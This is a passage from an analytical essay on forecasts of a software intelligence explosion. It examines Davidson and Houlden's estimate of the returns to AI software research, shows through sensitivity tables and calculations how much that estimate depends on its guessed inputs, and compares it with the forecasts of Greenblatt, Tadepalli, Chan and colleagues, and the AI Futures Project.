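This step also shrinks the gains made after pre-training, although the two doubling times don't measure those gains. Growth rates from separate sources add up, so the correction can be applied to pre-training alone. After the third step, about 2.1 of the 3 comes from pre-training and 0.9 from later improvements. Reducing only the pre-training part gives a total of 2.1 instead of 1.7, and the final estimate would be about 1.5.

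The last adjustment assumes that r falls as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden put those limits about ten orders of magnitude away. If r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over that distance, it loses 0.17 with each tenfold gain. They expected about three tenfold gains by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5, to 1.2.

The size of this deduction depends on when AI takes over the research. If that happened after only two tenfold gains, r would be about 1.4. Faster software progress raises the measured r but also uses up the remaining distance sooner.

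### Changing one or two steps

Davidson and Houlden treated 1.2 as a median and put the bounds three times lower and three times higher, at 0.4 and 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 1.28/2.20 = 58%

The table changes one or two steps at a time. It keeps the original's threefold margin on each side and its 30% reduction in r at the last step.

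| Change to the chain | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Capability factor of 1.7 (machine-learning experiments only) | 1.0 | 51% |
| Capability factor of 2.5 (human productivity studies only) | 1.5 | 68% |
| No gains after pre-training | 0.8 | 41% |
| Fixed compute halves r | 0.8 | 40% |
| Fixed compute cuts r by three quarters, as OpenAI's budget suggests | 0.4 | 8% |
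| Doubling time of 12 months instead of 16 | 1.6 | 71% |
| No decline in r before full automation | 1.7 | 74% |
| Capability factor of 1.7, and fixed compute halves r | 0.7 | 32% |
| Capability factor of 2.5, and doubling time of 12 months | 2.0 | 82% |

Almost all of these changes are defensible given the evidence from the earlier cases, yet the chance of acceleration ranges from 8% to 82% across them. So the 58% mostly reflects the particular guesses in the chain. The compute step has the largest effect, and its cut of a quarter isn't based on any data.

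The capability step has a similar weakness. Davidson and Houlden checked it with a separate estimate that counts only the computing needed to run AI systems. They reduced 1.4 to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency, then raised it to 1–2 for techniques such as distillation and lower-precision arithmetic. They concluded that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without better capabilities. But this estimate leaves out the three downward steps for fixed compute, hardware scale and approaching limits, which would reduce the range to about 0.3–0.6 if applied in full. That may be too harsh, since some of the techniques need few large experiments, but the check gives much less support than it seems to.

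### How much acceleration an r of 1.2 produces

In the simulation, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where p measures how much faster progress goes when AI labour increases. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions make p about 0.3, because extra researchers duplicate work and share a fixed stock of computers. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last. With p at 1, as in the simplest model, it would take 89% as long.

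The acceleration also ends early, because r starts to fall immediately. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away (the midpoint of the range in the simulation), an r that starts at 1.2 drops to 1 after less than two orders of magnitude, by which time the pace has risen by less than 15%. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for almost eight orders of magnitude, and the pace rises roughly 17-fold.

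At the median, most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from a separate assumption, that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast (with a range from 2 to 32). They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so the eightfold speed-up alone produces four years of overall progress in one. They put the probability of at least three years of progress in a single year at about 60%, and of at least ten years at about 20%. Reaching three years mainly requires that progress not slow down too soon, and reaching ten usually also requires high returns and limits on software progress that are still far off.

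### Why r is assumed to fall to zero

At the limit, r must be zero, because no amount of research can improve the software further. The model assumes that each doubling of software before then subtracts the same amount from r, so r has halved when software is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden say that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might drop while software is still far from the limit, if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

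One argument for some decline in r is that software may come to resemble the average field, where returns are lower. The hardware evidence is mixed. Returns measured by the price of computing fell after 2008, but transistor counts rose by about 6.5 orders of magnitude between 1971 and 2014 with no clear fall in r. If the limit had been ten orders of magnitude away in 1971 and r had declined evenly on the way there, it would have fallen by about two thirds by 2014. So either the limit was much further away, or returns can stay high for most of the distance to it.

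Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance for AI software from a rough comparison with the human brain. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain uses about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. That leaves room for a gain of about four orders of magnitude, and they allow for a range of two to six.

Human learning could be far from optimal. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but, by the forecasters' estimate, takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years. Language models train best with about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained for longer could match a brain while using four to five orders of magnitude less computation. Nobody knows whether the rule transfers, so the forecasters allow for a gain of 10- to 100,000-fold. Experts also spend only part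 of their lives learning material relevant to their work, which adds a factor of 3 to 10. With better data and learning algorithms, the total gain comes to 6–16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated researchers.

Davidson based these figures on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain, followed by reviews. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range could also include closer limits. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the accelerating phase lasts less than two orders of magnitude, although fast progress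 continues longer.

### What other forecasters estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based his estimate on language models instead of image recognition. He estimated that software improved three- to fourfold a year while research compute grew fourfold and the quality-adjusted workforce doubled. He counted the doubled workforce as only 1.6 times as much labour, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times slower, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

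A reader found an error in his first calculation. With a 3.5-fold yearly gain, the corrected formula is

0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 0.90

A fourfold gain would give 0.99. Greenblatt had assumed that doubling training efficiency roughly doubles the labour AI can supply. After Davidson explained his conversion, Greenblatt thought it more likely that labour rises with the square of training efficiency, which doubles r from 0.90 to 1.8. Both calculations use the same historical data, so the conversion from capability to copies alone moves r across the threshold. Greenblatt put the probability of a large explosion driven by software alone at roughly 50%.

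Tadepalli avoids this conversion by treating efficiency and capability separately. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks left to humans put a ceiling on research, however many copies of the AI run. If AI becomes able to do half of those tasks, the ceiling rises about sixfold under his estimate of how well one task can substitute for another. To measure capability, he uses METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and an assumption about how task lengths are distributed. The length in METR's data has doubled every four to seven months.

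Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration, which happens in 49% of his simulations. Large gains in capability can make up for low returns to efficiency in Davidson and Houlden's chain, but not in Tadepalli's model, where smarter systems still need enough computing to do all the tasks they have taken over.

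In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, better software also speeds up hardware research and the wider economy. A simplified version of the model produces explosive growth if

0.5·f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5·f_h > 1

where each f is the share of tasks that AI performs. The subscripts stand for general research (A), the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S) and hardware research (h). The coefficient of 5 comes from the transistor data. The coefficient for software is 1, a rounded value between 0.825 for Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. Fully automated software research alone therefore reaches the threshold without crossing it, and any automation elsewhere tips the balance.

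Even the Stockfish value would be enough if AI also did 5% of the tasks in the other three areas, which would bring the total to about 1.15. But if r for hardware were 2 instead of 5, the total would be almost exactly 1. In a simple simulation in the 2026 version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 forecasts for fixed hardware because it includes feedback through chips and investment.

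In 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, took central estimates of r of 1.2 to 1.9 directly from Ho and Whitfill instead of using the chain, and discussed compute as a separate obstacle. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about their own figures, because the data give only an average rate of software progress and the measures of research effort are poor.

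The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses a model in the style of Jones. Its 2025 forecast relied less on r than on how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation is that their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that forecast's median. The group's later AI Futures Model includes "research taste", the judgement that helps a researcher choose good experiments, so progress in the model doesn't depend only on adding copies.

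| Forecast | Starting point | r for software | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | 0.5–2 | Capability and fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Capability, fixed hardware and approaching limits |
| Greenblatt | Language models | 0.9 or 1.8 | Fixed compute, without or with the larger capability conversion |
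| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Chess and other software | About 1 | Feedback through hardware and the economy, outside r |
| Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | 1.2–1.9 | No adjustment to r for capability or fixed hardware |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI progress | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability | Tasks that AI can't yet do |

The six forecasts' values are close together, but they measure different things. Four of the forecasts share an author and rely on data or methods from Erdil and colleagues. The agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements would be.

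### Multiplied guesses

An estimate built from a chain of rough factors can look more precise than it is. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs are partly guesswork. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say its specific numbers deserve little faith, so they use a wide range.

The width of the range is reasonable if each step is fairly accurate. One way to check this is to assume that each of the five adjustments could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, with independent errors. Combining these errors with the published interval of 0.8–2.4 for image recognition gives a 90% interval of about a factor of three either way, which is close to the range used. If each adjustment could be wrong by a factor of two, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 6.

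Widening the range hardly changes the chance that r exceeds 1, because the median is close to that threshold, but it makes very fast and very slow outcomes more likely. A shared error is more serious than independent ones because it moves the median. For example, if the count of image-recognition authors is a poor measure of research effort, the error affects all five steps.

### Copies and smarter researchers

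Another objection is that no number of ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Davidson accepts that most progress in an explosion would probably come from smarter systems, but replies that the conversion only has to hold for small steps. If a somewhat better researcher speeds up progress 1.5-fold, and tripling the number of average researchers does the same, the model counts the improvement as a tripling of copies. It counts each further improvement of the same size as another tripling. After many steps, the total may correspond to an absurd number of people, but this doesn't matter as long as each improvement in ability keeps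 producing the same speed-up.

That defence is coherent, but it depends on data from within the human range. Davidson's median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research progress four times as fast. When he recalculated the speed-up from a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of how much compute separates weaker from stronger experts, he got 2.2 times. He thought the gap suggested that he may have given capability too much weight, but he also thought the lower figure had implausible implications. Ability could also matter more above the human range, because the first system to surpass all humans might easily find many ideas that were out of reach for everyone before.

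Adding copies has limits too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if research can be divided among only so many workers, an explosion could be slower or not happen at all. It adds that automation could help in other ways, because AI systems could improve their judgement much faster than people do and would presumably not leave to start a competitor.

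### Forecasts beyond the data

Forecasters apply an exponent estimated from human research to a far larger workforce. Full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Chan and colleagues note that at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow another hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

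Reaching the limits would also take a large increase in cumulative research. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings of software, so even if r stayed at 1.2, cumulative research would have to double 28 times. By the narrow count of authors, research on image recognition doubled about nine times in ten years, and that count starts with very few people. The data are therefore more useful for estimating returns over the first few doublings after full automation than over the whole distance to the limits.

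A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from January 2026, argues that even the start of an explosion may be unpredictable. AI might be able to increase some ingredient of research that humans can barely increase, such as the ability to form good theories from very few experiments. Forecasters could not then estimate the returns to that ingredient from human data. The post's author replies that early automated research may look a lot like human research on a larger scale, especially while people still manage it. If returns at that stage are too low, an explosion is less likely to begin. The commenter responds that when a generation of AI fails to trigger an explosion, this shows only that its own level of ability is not enough, and the next generation might still succeed.

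### Evidence that would change the estimates

The same post lists observations that would make its author expect a software-driven explosion. AI progress that keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limits would be strong evidence, because more computing could no longer explain the acceleration. So would a good randomised trial of research labour. Companies keeping up with rivals that have more computing would be medium evidence. Large productivity gains from automated coding would be weaker evidence, because choosing good research directions is likely to matter more once AI does all the work.

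To assess compute bottlenecks, the author would look at whether universities with few chips, or Chinese companies under export restrictions, keep finding important algorithms. The author would also look at whether training methods developed in small projects work in large ones.

Evidence about future diminishing returns is harder to get, because we can infer little from present progress about ideas that nobody has yet looked for. Another breakthrough in about 2027 as large as AlexNet or the transformer would suggest that major ideas are not becoming rarer, as would evidence from neuroscience that the brain uses much more efficient learning algorithms. The author expects reasonably decisive evidence on the whole question by 2030.

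Tadepalli calculated that, in his model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.
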